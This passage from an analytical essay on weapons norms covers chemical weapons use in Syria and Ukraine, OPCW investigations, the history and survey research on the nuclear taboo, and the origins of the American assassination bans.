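The stronger reaction came after the war. The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993 and in force since 1997, bans making and owning chemical weapons as well as using them. It set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to inspect member states. Price regards the treaty as the world's response to Iraq. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* argues that the major powers gave these weapons up once nuclear weapons had made them redundant. The two accounts are compatible, since disgust at Halabja would probably not have been enough if Washington and Moscow had still wanted their stockpiles.

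### Syria after 2013

In 2013, Price thought that the sarin attack near Damascus was strengthening the taboo. Besides the denials and the outrage, he pointed out that Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes, which left only six states outside it. He also saw few governments waiting to follow Syria's example. He thought the Bush administration had damaged the taboo on torture more than Syria had damaged the one on chemical weapons, because many governments might be willing to copy the administration.

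For a year events seemed to prove him right. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, and other countries helped to destroy them. But the government had kept some back, and in 2014 its helicopters began dropping chlorine. Any state may own chlorine, because people need it to treat water and make plastics, but the Convention forbids its use as a weapon. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A year later chlorine killed 43 people in Douma. The United States launched missiles at Syrian government sites after both attacks, and Britain and France joined in after the second. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay, the government's smaller attacks were largely useless militarily. However, the rebels in Douma agreed to leave the day after the attack there.

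Russia tried to stop other states from establishing who was responsible, and in November 2017 it vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had been naming culprits. The OPCW's members responded in June 2018 by giving the organisation's own staff the power to do so. In 2020 its investigators attributed three attacks to the Syrian air force, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's right to vote. The investigators' fifth report found that a Syrian helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring dozens of civilians. Ukraine welcomed that finding in its *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 111th session* of the OPCW's council in March 2026, more than nine years after the attack and over a year after Bashar al-Assad lost power.

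Price was right that the Syrian government would keep denying its attacks, which it did until it fell, and that other states would not rush to use nerve gas in war. He was too hopeful about Syria, where the government learned to attack on a smaller scale, usually with a common industrial chemical that made denial easier. A government that denies such attacks probably fears condemnation, but its denials are little reason to expect the attacks to stop. Other governments reacted far more strongly to Syria's attacks than they had to Iraq's, with military strikes and a new power to name those responsible. Syria alone therefore does not support the conclusion in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay that the ban is "eroding fast".

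### Nerve agents against individuals

The essay's other evidence is two assassination attempts. In February 2017, assassins killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport. In March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. The Skripals survived, but a local woman died that July after her partner found a perfume bottle containing the poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

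More than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats. The treaty's lists of controlled chemicals had left out Novichoks, partly because outsiders were unsure of their structure, until the OPCW's members added them in 2019. The poisonings continued. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a Novichok poisoning in 2020 and died in a Russian prison in 2024. Five European governments have since concluded that he was poisoned there with epibatidine, a different toxin, and that Russia had the means and opportunity to do it.

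The Convention covers murder as well as war, so all these attacks violated it, but they are weaker evidence about restraint on the battlefield. A secret poisoning resembles the court murders that first led rulers to outlaw poison, according to one account Price cites, and a state that would kill one exile this way may still not want to gas a division. The killers may also have wanted people to recognise the poison and be frightened, in which case the stigma was part of the weapon's appeal.

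### Public support and private views

When violators deny using chemical weapons, they show that they expect other people to object. It is harder to establish whether people really do object, because someone who privately favours using gas may not admit it to an interviewer. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, used a list experiment to try to measure the gap between Americans' stated and private views.

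The researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees a short list of ordinary statements, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive statement about using chemical weapons. Respondents report only how many statements they support, not which ones, so nobody has to reveal an opinion on the sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average answers gives an estimate of the share of people who support it. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3, for example, the estimate would be 30 per cent. Comparing this estimate with the answers to a direct question shows roughly how many people hide their view.

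In three list experiments, Blair, Chu and Schwartz estimated that between 10 and 17 per cent of Americans misreported their preferences about chemical weapons when asked directly. They call these people "insincere norm-holders". List experiments give rather imprecise estimates because the other statements on the lists add a lot of noise, and these three covered only one country. Still, most of the declared opposition appears sincere.

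The insincere minority helps to uphold the taboo while it keeps quiet, because everyone else counts its members as opponents of gas. If a popular leader began to defend the use of gas openly, they could change sides quickly, and measured opposition would fall faster than people's real beliefs changed.

### The rule on tear gas

A riot control agent is a chemical that irritates the eyes and airways, and its effects fade soon after exposure ends. The most common is CS, a form of tear gas. Police in many countries can legally use it on crowds, but Article I(5) of the Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits its members from using riot control agents as a method of warfare.

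A government may use tear gas on its own citizens but not on enemy soldiers, because the gas is more dangerous in war. Rioters can usually run away from it safely, but soldiers who leave a trench to escape it may be shelled. Soldiers also cannot tell at first whether a cloud is tear gas or something deadly, and may retaliate with something deadly. Negotiators had a further reason for caution from the First World War, when both French and German troops tried irritants before Germany released chlorine at Ypres.

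The United States resisted this reasoning for years. In 1965 officials first presented the use of CS in Vietnam as a humane way to deal with fighters hiding among civilians, but American forces were soon using it regularly in combat to drive enemy fighters out of bunkers and tunnels. Price notes that the US government maintained that this was not chemical warfare. In 1975 President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of irritants in war, except for certain defensive purposes such as rescuing downed airmen.

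The Convention does not define "method of warfare", so lawyers can still argue about cases like rescues or riots in prison camps. But dropping tear gas into an occupied trench during an assault is clearly a method of warfare. Russia denies that its forces do this and has not claimed that the Convention permits it.

### Grenades dropped from drones

Ukraine accuses Russia of doing this thousands of times. The munitions it names most often are two hand grenades, the K-51 and the newer RG-Vo, which contain the tear gas CS or an older one, CN. An addendum to Ukraine's *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 109th session*, from July 2025, describes a video that a Russian special forces unit posted on Telegram that January, with a caption explaining the sequence of events. In the video, a drone drops an object resembling an RG-Vo, which gives off thick whitish smoke for 20 to 30 seconds.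 The Ukrainian soldiers leave their shelter and move to another dugout. A second drone, steered through a fibre-optic cable so that jamming cannot stop it, then attacks with ordinary explosive.

The tear gas in this method mainly drives soldiers out of cover so that explosives can kill them. It can also kill by itself in a closed dugout, and Ukrainian prosecutors attributed three deaths to chemicals in their regional cases. Small drones have made the tactic easier because an operator can place a single grenade at the entrance to a dugout, whereas older methods of delivery needed artillery or a favourable wind.

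The only running totals of such attacks are Ukrainian. Euromaidan Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog finds prohibited CS tear gas use against Ukraine forces* (2024) gives the earliest total cited here. Two come from Ukraine's statements to the OPCW. Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Reports Over 13,300 Russian Chemical Attacks Since 2022* and a Reuters report, carried by Dunya News as *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), give the later ones.

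| Date of count | Cases recorded by Ukraine | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 626 | Euromaidan Press |
| June 2025 | over 9,905 | Ukraine's statement, 109th session |
| March 2026 | over 12,500 | Ukraine's statement, 111th session |
| Mid-2026 | over 13,300 | Kyiv Post |
| November 2026 | over 14,000 | Dunya News |

These figures all come from one side in the war and are not fully comparable. The June 2025 total starts in February 2023, while the others go back to 2022. The armed forces' Support Forces, quoted in Ukrinform's *Russian troops use chemical munitions nearly 400 times in February*, gave a total of more than 13,000 while Ukraine's diplomats were still using 12,500. By mid-2025 Ukrainian prosecutors had information on more than 6,000 possible chemical attacks but had verified only 72. Most of the reports in the wider count did not identify the type of munition, and frightened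 soldiers can mistake ordinary smoke for gas. But 2,591 soldiers had sought medical care for symptoms of exposure by June 2025, and many attacks probably went unrecorded.

Taken at face value, the totals imply about 550 cases a month between early 2024 and June 2025, about 300 a month from then until March 2026, and fewer than 200 a month after that. Individual months vary a good deal, with 224 cases in January 2026 and nearly 400 in February. Ukraine's defence ministry describes the level in the first half of 2026 as "consistently high", but by its own numbers the practice seems to have grown fastest in 2024 and slowed since, though apparently without stopping. Ukraine dates the increase from late 2023, when the RG-Vo grenade reached Russian units. If that is right, the increase involved more than a few crews improvising with police supplies.

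The use of tear gas in Ukraine is a different kind of violation from the chemical attacks in Syria. No single grenade was shocking enough to make presidents and prime ministers respond publicly, and the victims were soldiers, who die in much larger numbers from other weapons. By the third year of the war, tear gas was a regular part of trench fighting along much of the front.

### What the OPCW confirmed

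In May 2024 the OPCW considered the accusations from both sides "insufficiently substantiated" and noted that neither had formally asked it to investigate, according to Kyiv Independent's *Watchdog*. Ukraine then requested a technical assistance visit, in which the organisation sends experts to collect and check evidence. There were three such visits, and each confirmed CS:

- The first report, in November 2024, concerned an incident on 20 September near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region. Ukraine handed over a grenade and two soil samples from a trench. Two laboratories, working separately, found CS in the grenade and in the soil beside it, as the OPCW (2024) reported.
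- The second, in February 2025, found CS in the samples from all three incidents that Ukraine had reported from October 2024.
- The third, in June 2025, found CS in every grenade collected from the dugouts concerned, and in the soil and plants around them, according to Euromaidan Press' *"Lilac" CS gas, outlawed since 1925, is now Russia's silent weapon*.

None of these reports identified who had used the gas. In a note quoted in *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* (Rozei, 2025), the OPCW's staff explained that their mandate "was never to look at where the grenades came from". Their task was to establish whether the grenades had been found along the front. News reports often miss this distinction. Kyiv Post, for example, credits the organisation with confirming chemicals "used by Russian forces".

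In November 2026 the OPCW circulated, at Ukraine's request, a 79-page report on Ukraine's own investigation of the Illinka attack, which blames Russian troops. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* that the OPCW gave technical help and found that Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards, but the attribution remains Ukraine's. Ukrainian investigators also named a Russian colonel suspected of ordering attacks with CS grenades in the same region, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026). They had named another colonel in February 2025 over an attack in the Donetsk region.

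Even without an OPCW attribution, the evidence for Russian use of CS is strong. The grenades were found at Ukrainian positions, Ukraine traces the RG-Vo to Russian manufacturers and says its own forces have none in service, and at least one Russian unit seems to have advertised the tactic. Rejecting this evidence would mean believing that Ukraine repeatedly planted grenades in its own trenches and deceived the OPCW about how it obtained them.

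### Chloropicrin, denials and the November 2026 conference

A more serious charge concerns chloropicrin, a choking agent that armies used in the First World War and that farmers still use as a pesticide. The United States accused Russia of using it in May 2024, and Germany repeated the accusation in March 2026 in the *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski* (2026). Korczynski, Germany's deputy representative at the OPCW, said that Dutch and German intelligence agencies had established the use of chloropicrin in June 2025. He described thousands of cases of chemical use with "corresponding logistics, modus operandi instructions, and official backing", and accused the Russian leadership of endorsing them.

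The public evidence for chloropicrin is thinner than for CS. It rests mainly on intelligence that outsiders cannot check, and the OPCW's three visits confirmed CS but not chloropicrin. If Russian forces have used chloropicrin, they have moved from an irritant that police may use to a chemical that the Convention lists among those with a history as weapons. Dutch intelligence has warned that the practice could become normal.

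Russia denies all of it and makes the same accusations against Ukraine. According to Rozei, its delegation questioned the chain of custody in early 2025 and said the second OPCW report contained discrepancies. In July 2026 its representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, told the OPCW's council that Ukrainian forces had used chloropicrin on 6 January and 17 April, according to Aleshin (2026), writing for the Russian broadcaster Vesti. That November he said Ukraine's investigation relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. The OPCW has not confirmed the Russian accusations.

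The denials fit Price's argument that a violator who hides an act still shows some respect for the rule. But that respect seems to come mostly from diplomats. A government can deny the tactic in The Hague while one of its units posts footage of it online, and soldiers probably learn more about what is acceptable from the footage. The rule against riot control agents in war has eroded in Russian practice, since Russian forces have apparently broken it for several years without a serious attempt to stop. There is much less sign of erosion elsewhere, as no other government has defended the practice or announced plans to copy it.

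The Convention's member states met in The Hague from 23 to 27 November 2026. Officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using riot control agents on the battlefield. Russia also ran for a seat on the OPCW's 41-member executive council and lost for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported. The defeat hurt Russia's standing, though 46 governments still supported its bid. Ukraine had asked in July 2025 for an independent mechanism to identify those responsible for the attacks, and sixteen months later the 34 countries still listed identifying them among the "next steps".

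## Nuclear weapons and the tradition of non-use

States have repeatedly broken the ban on chemical weapons, and each time the reaction of other governments gave some indication of how strong the ban was. The nuclear taboo cannot be judged this way because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. Researchers have instead studied the records of governments that considered nuclear use, surveyed the public about hypothetical wars, and examined other restraints that failed.

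### How nuclear weapons became a class apart

In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted that the whole world would accept the use of nuclear weapons once other countries had them. Many American officials agreed. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) traces how their use became stigmatized instead.

In 1945 few people objected to the atomic bombings apart from pacifists, some church leaders and some of the atomic scientists. About 86 per cent of Americans polled shortly after the war approved. But people might still come to see the bomb either as one more weapon for destroying cities, which is how the US Air Force planned to use it, or as something like poison gas, which armies had used throughout one world war and mostly left alone in the next. The Franck report of June 1945, in which scientists proposed alternatives to dropping the bomb on Japan,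 expressed the hope that people would treat it like gas. Some officials feared that they would. When news of radiation deaths arrived from Japan, the War Department and General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, played down the evidence, apparently because radiation made the bomb look like a chemical weapon.

President Truman treated the bomb as special from early on. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, he halted further atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 he gave custody of the weapons to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, and refused to let the armed forces have them. But he also started the enormous build-up that put nuclear weapons at the centre of American strategy.

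The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" helped to set nuclear weapons apart from conventional ones. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime research, drafted an early version of it for a joint statement by the United States, Britain and Canada in November 1945. He later said that he had mainly meant biological weapons. The UN General Assembly repeated his wording in its first resolution, and in August 1948 a UN commission defined the category as atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, plus any comparable future weapons. This definition grouped the atomic bomb with gas rather than with incendiary bombs, even though incendiaries had killed at least as many people in one night in Tokyo as the atomic bomb killed immediately in Hiroshima.

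Much of the pressure for a taboo came from people with no control over the weapons. In 1950 some 500 million people signed the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb. The communist-led World Peace Council had started the petition, and discrediting nuclear weapons suited the Soviet Union because the United States was far ahead in them. Soviet diplomats also kept proposing a ban on nuclear use while their own government was building bombs. American leaders considered this propaganda, but they felt obliged to join disarmament talks, which spread the idea that nuclear weapons needed special treatment. Tannenwald also points to the consciences of individual leaders and to repetition, since every crisis that passed without nuclear use made non-use look more like an established rule.

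The United States resisted a ban on use throughout this period, which counts against the view that powerful states invent norms to suit themselves. The nuclear powers still have not accepted a general ban. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, but it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake. The nuclear taboo therefore has less legal support than the ban on gas, or even the submarine rules that failed in 1939.

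### Decisions against use

In late November 1950, after Chinese troops had entered the Korean War, Truman let slip at a press conference that atomic weapons were under active consideration. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. Earlier that month, a State Department officer had warned that people saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", and that world opinion would react quite differently to an atomic strike than to a conventional one, even if the military results were identical.

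Truman's advisers once considered destroying a large dam on the Yalu River, according to Dean Rusk, then a senior State Department official, whose account Tannenwald retells. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, flew over the dam and dropped the largest conventional bomb in the American arsenal, which left only a small scar. He reported that breaking the dam would take nuclear weapons, and Truman refused to use them. The usual practical objections did not apply, because the target was definite and the conventional weapon had failed. But Truman also feared starting a third world war, and nobody can now tell how much of his refusal came from that fear and how much from his horror of the bomb.

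General Kenneth Nichols, the Pentagon's leading promoter of nuclear weapons, pressed the Joint Chiefs to use them in Korea, partly to show that the United States would use any weapon it had. Tannenwald takes this as a sign that a norm was forming, since Nichols wanted to stop people from treating the weapons as special. In March 1953, President Eisenhower also agreed with his secretary of state, Dulles, that they would somehow have to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". In May, his National Security Council approved a contingency plan for attacking China if the truce talks broke down. American forces would use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dug-in positions, then hit them with tactical atomic weapons. Russian drone crews would later combine tear gas and explosives in a similar way. China agreed to acceptable terms a few weeks after the plan was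 approved, so Eisenhower never had to decide whether to carry it out.

President Nixon came closer to a decision. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few associates prepared Operation Duck Hook, a massive attack on North Vietnam that might have included nuclear strikes on the main passes of its supply route. A separate, even more secret study dealt with using tactical nuclear weapons on the railway lines from China. Nixon cancelled Duck Hook after huge anti-war protests that October. Kissinger later denied that the government had considered nuclear weapons in any concrete crisis, which Tannenwald thinks is an overstatement. She concludes that Nixon did not share the taboo but that other people's belief in it restrained him. But the protesters were demonstrating against the war and knew nothing of the nuclear plans, so their effect on Nixon is good evidence that public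 anger can stop an escalation and weaker evidence of a taboo on nuclear weapons in particular.

### What Americans tell pollsters

American views of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have changed a great deal. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, reports the answers to a poll question from November 1945 that researchers repeated in 2015:

| What should the United States have done? | 1945 | 2015 |
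|---|---|---|
| Dropped both bombs, as it did | 53.5% | 28.5% |
| Quickly used many more before Japan could surrender | 22.7% | 2.9% |
| Demonstrated the bomb over an unpopulated area | 13.8% | 31.6% |
| Used no atomic bombs | 4.5% | 14.4% |

This fits the growth of a taboo, but it is easier to regret a distant war than to give up an advantage in a current one. Survey experiments are designed to come closer to a real decision. Researchers randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a news story about a crisis. If the groups' answers differ, the likely reason is the difference between the stories.

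*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) presented Americans with a plan to destroy an al-Qaeda weapons laboratory and varied how likely conventional and nuclear strikes were to succeed. Roughly a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. The paper concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear use, and that people who opposed it mainly feared setting a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

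A 2017 study by Sagan and Valentino used a scenario modelled on the end of the war with Japan. In it, Iran has started a war that has already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president can continue with a ground invasion, which would kill another 20,000, or attack an Iranian city from the air to force a surrender. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a page from CISAC, Stanford's security studies centre, Sagan reports that 60 per cent of respondents approved of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, and the same share approved of one that would kill two million. Support for a conventional attack that would kill 100,000 was 67 per cent.

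In another version of the survey, the United States could also end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual figure without political power. Preble notes that 41.1 per cent chose this deal, but 40.3 per cent chose the nuclear strike even though it was no longer needed to avoid an invasion. Some respondents gave revenge as a reason, and a few called Iranians cockroaches. Sagan concluded that American support for protecting civilians was shallow.

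*The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery, 2020) repeated a key question from the Iran study but changed what came before it. More than 80 per cent of respondents agreed at least somewhat that civilians should never be the object of an attack, according to a summary by UMass Amherst, where Carpenter teaches. People who had only been asked to think about law and ethics beforehand were much less likely to approve of striking the city. *Americans are shockingly willing to kill civilians* (2019), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, disputes the claim in its title. In it, one of the two researchers wrote that reminders of the Geneva Conventions reversed the result on saturation bombing. She argued that human rights groups and generals would supply those reminders in a real crisis.

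Other researchers changed what respondents knew about the weapon. *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?* (Koch and Wells, 2019) starts from a survey in which a third of Americans said they would support a nuclear strike on North Korea. In Koch and Wells's own experiment, published in 2021, vivid information about what a nuclear attack does to people reduced support, for both moral and selfish reasons. An explicit risk of nuclear retaliation also reduced support, according to Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* (2022).

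These replies show that American support is not fixed at 60 per cent, but they do not show that the lower figures are the true ones. A public debate before a nuclear strike would probably include lawyers and photographs of burns, but it would also include the families of dead soldiers and a president arguing for the strike. Reminding people of the law may also indicate to them which answer the researcher considers respectable. Sagan and Valentino continued the argument with their critics in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, where both sides agreed that they wanted to learn how to strengthen such norms.

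### A ranking of six kinds of weapon

Most of these studies offered respondents a nuclear strike and at most one alternative, but Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, offered many. In January 2023 they surveyed 1,046 American adults about an imaginary conflict in which Japan, a US ally, faces China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea. In the scenario, the United States is considering an attack on a factory that makes weapons for enemy warships.

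The study was a conjoint experiment. The researchers randomly varied several features of each option to estimate the separate effect of each feature. The factory was Chinese or Russian. The weapon was cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear. The chance of success was 65 or 95 per cent, and the strike would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Each respondent saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval), and then had to pick one from each pair. This produced more than 20,000 ratings. The table gives the average effect of each change on the rating, with the other features held constant.

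| Change to the strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional | +0.06 |
| Cluster instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount of" deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

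People therefore objected to the kind of weapon even when the expected deaths and the chance of success were the same. The order hardly depended on whether the target was Chinese or Russian. It is not equally firm all the way down, though. In these ratings the gaps between cyber and conventional weapons and between chemical and biological ones are small enough to be chance. The large drop comes between cluster munitions and the three weapons of mass destruction, with nuclear weapons clearly last. (An earlier survey by Michal Smetana and colleagues had found chemical weapons more disliked than nuclear ones.)

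Allison and colleagues call casualties the strongest influence on support for a strike. Of their respondents, 71 per cent said the number of deaths was very important to them, compared with 58 per cent for the type of weapon. But in the ratings, changing a strike from conventional to nuclear lowered approval more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount".

Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* reports that when a nuclear strike had a 95 per cent chance of success and a non-nuclear one only 65 per cent, respondents chose the non-nuclear strike 76 per cent of the time, even though it was seven times more likely to fail (35 per cent against 5 per cent). The non-nuclear strike could use any of the other five kinds of weapon, so it was not always conventional.

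Other features of a strike affected approval less when the strike was nuclear. A better chance of success raised approval about half as much for a nuclear strike as for a conventional one. Massive casualties lowered approval by about 0.30 for a nuclear strike, compared with 0.72 for a conventional one. This may help explain why Sagan and Valentino found the same support for killing 100,000 people as for killing two million. Perhaps the word "nuclear" already implies mass death. But part of the effect could come from the approval scale, because nuclear strikes already scored below 2 and had little room to fall.

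There is good evidence that the perceived likelihood of retaliation did not produce the ranking. When Allison and colleagues asked how likely China was to respond with a major counterattack, the answers barely differed between conventional weapons (87.1 per cent) and chemical ones (87.6 per cent). Respondents considered cluster munitions the most likely to provoke a counterattack, yet they were fairly tolerant of them. The researchers did not ask how bad the retaliation would be, though, and a Chinese nuclear response would be far worse than a conventional one. Fear of retaliation could therefore still explain opposition to nuclear weapons, if not to the others.

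### Why a choice and a yes-or-no question give different answers

Suppose 100 people all prefer a conventional strike to a nuclear one, but 60 of them would back a president who ordered the nuclear strike anyway. Sixty per cent would say yes if asked whether they supported the president's decision, but none would pick the nuclear strike if asked to choose between the two. Both results would be accurate, because people can accept a nuclear strike without preferring it.

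Preble points out that respondents in the Iran study rated the strike that would kill two million civilians as worse than the ground invasion, yet at least 59 per cent said they would support a president who ordered the strike. Koch and Wells likewise found more support for a nuclear attack when it was the president's decision. In a real crisis, the public's preferences matter most while leaders are still comparing options. After a leader has chosen, it matters more whether the public will accept the decision. A determined president therefore has little reason to hold back if the public would rather avoid nuclear use but would support it afterwards.

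A forced choice distorts opinion because respondents cannot reject both strikes. Those in the 2026 study chose the nuclear strike 32.7 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance, but their average rating was "somewhat disapprove". The scenarios also had different stakes. In the Iran study, a nuclear strike would save 20,000 American soldiers, and the enemy had no nuclear weapons. In the East China Sea scenario, it would destroy one factory, and the enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

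Respondents still chose the nuclear strike about a quarter of the time when it was the more effective option. If a taboo makes an act unthinkable whatever the benefit, a good part of the American public does not hold one against nuclear weapons. It has a strong aversion to them that a large enough benefit can overcome. Logan (2025), in *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, infers from such surveys that non-use may depend on restraint among national security elites, since most people seldom think about nuclear weapons and know little about them. In 1953, though, Eisenhower and Dulles wanted to destroy the taboo and were hindered by the public, so it seems risky to rely on either group alone.

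### Would one successful use end the taboo?

Gibbons and Lieber (2018), in *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?*, argue that the taboo's durability depends on why people hold it. If they think nuclear use is morally wrong, they can condemn a violation and keep the norm. If they mainly expect it to bring escalation, retaliation or imitation, the norm depends on that expectation. If a state used one small nuclear weapon, won its war and suffered no disaster, other governments would conclude that the danger had been exaggerated, and the taboo could collapse quickly. Gibbons and Lieber compare the taboo with the norm against strategic bombing, which broke down in the Second World War, and judge the nuclear norm much more fragile than most analysts believe.

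Parts of the comparison hold up well. The 1939 promises not to bomb cities depended on the enemy's restraint, and much nuclear restraint does too. British and American leaders came to defend area bombing as a way to shorten the war and save their own men, the argument that persuaded many respondents in the Iran study.

But the bombing norm was much weaker. No government had ratified the rules of 1923, and *Most humane of all weapons*, a study of American precision bombing, describes the years between the wars as a time of intense dispute over what the norm should be. Nuclear non-use has lasted more than eighty years. The bombing norm also gave way gradually, through lost crews, stray bombs and targets that were partly military, so each government could present its next step as a small one. No government could present a nuclear explosion that way.

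The atomic bombings of 1945 are an awkward case for the theory. Most Americans considered them a great success, nobody retaliated, and the taboo formed afterwards. Governments also rebuilt the ban on gas after its use became routine on the Western Front. In both cases, people responded to the weapon's use by treating it as different from other weapons. But in 1945 only the United States had the bomb. If a country used one successfully today, eight other nuclear-armed governments would study how it was done.

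The surveys give mixed evidence about whether moral or strategic beliefs support the taboo. The fear of precedent that Press and colleagues found among opponents of nuclear use is strategic, but the ranking that Allison and colleagues found looks more like a moral reaction to categories of weapon. Gibbons and Lieber are right that a small, successful strike would be more dangerous to the norm than a catastrophic one. But the experience with gas suggests that other governments' responses would matter at least as much as the military result.

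### Threats, treaties and testing since 2022

On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, President Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences greater than any in their history. Three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces onto higher alert. That September he promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and said he was not bluffing. Russia later stationed tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus. In November 2024 it widened the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons to include attacks by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support.

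Russia then suffered several of the setbacks that its threats seemed meant to prevent. Ukraine retook the city of Kherson in November 2022, weeks after Russia had declared it part of Russia. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops invaded Russia's Kursk region, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed some of the bombers in Russia's nuclear force. Russia responded with conventional weapons each time. Its threats did have some effect, since Western governments delayed sending certain weapons for fear of escalation. Other nuclear states may conclude that threats work even when they aren't carried out.

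Countries that had stayed neutral over the war also condemned the threats. In November 2022 China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons over Ukraine. Later that month the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, China and India, declared both inadmissible. Nuclear threats were not new, however. Tannenwald wrote in 1999 that the United States had seriously considered or threatened nuclear use on more occasions than any other nuclear power.

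The arms control agreements around the taboo have weakened more clearly. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, ended in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. In 2023 Russia also withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered American testing to resume on an equal basis with other countries, though his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. None of this amounts to using a nuclear weapon in war, but Tannenwald regards arms control agreements as part of what upholds the taboo, because they create more places where a government would have to defend a decision to use the bomb.

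Charli Carpenter, a critic of the Iran survey, argued in 2025 that the taboo was stronger than ever, whereas Gibbons and Lieber had judged it fragile seven years earlier. Both could be right, since people can widely accept a norm and still abandon it after one successful violation. In *Five questions on the logic of nuclear nonuse*, an interview published by IGCC, a University of California institute, Stacie Goddard warns against assuming that a norm either holds or fails.

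Carpenter has a strong case that leaders do not treat nuclear use as a normal option. Within months of taking office, Eisenhower discussed ways to destroy the taboo, while Putin threatened nuclear use when a war was going badly but did not carry it out. The claim that the taboo is "stronger than ever" is harder to defend against the 1990s, when Washington and Moscow were cutting their arsenals and governments were negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests.

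## Assassination and drone strikes since 2001

The American rule against assassination concerns an act rather than a weapon, but the armed drone made that act much easier. The rule weakened through hundreds of small strikes, whereas the nuclear taboo, if it ends, will probably end with one explosion that everybody notices. It is hard to say which of the strikes mattered most.

*Killing Norms Softly* (Banka and Quinn, 2018) defines *targeted killing* as the deliberate killing of an individual whom a government has identified and approved as a target in advance, without involving an independent court. In everyday speech, *assassination* means much the same thing, especially when the victim is a leader, but governments that practise targeted killing insist that the two are different.

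### The American bans

In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro. The committee wanted a law against assassination, but President Ford issued an executive order instead, in February 1976. A president can change such an order without Congress or even telling the public. Ford's order banned "political assassination". President Reagan's Executive Order 12333, of December 1981, banned "assassination", without the word "political". Neither order defined assassination.

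In 1984 Oliver North, on Reagan's National Security Council staff, proposed hiring Lebanese teams to kill the people behind bombings of American facilities. The CIA's general counsel thought self-defence could justify this, but its deputy director thought the ban forbade it. Reagan approved the plan, then dropped it after a prospective contractor set off an unauthorised car bomb that killed 80 people. After al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in 1998, President Clinton authorised the CIA to capture Osama bin Laden and to kill him if he resisted. CIA officers took this to mean they could kill him only during a genuine attempt at capture. One senior officer later said he would have refused a direct order to kill bin Laden.

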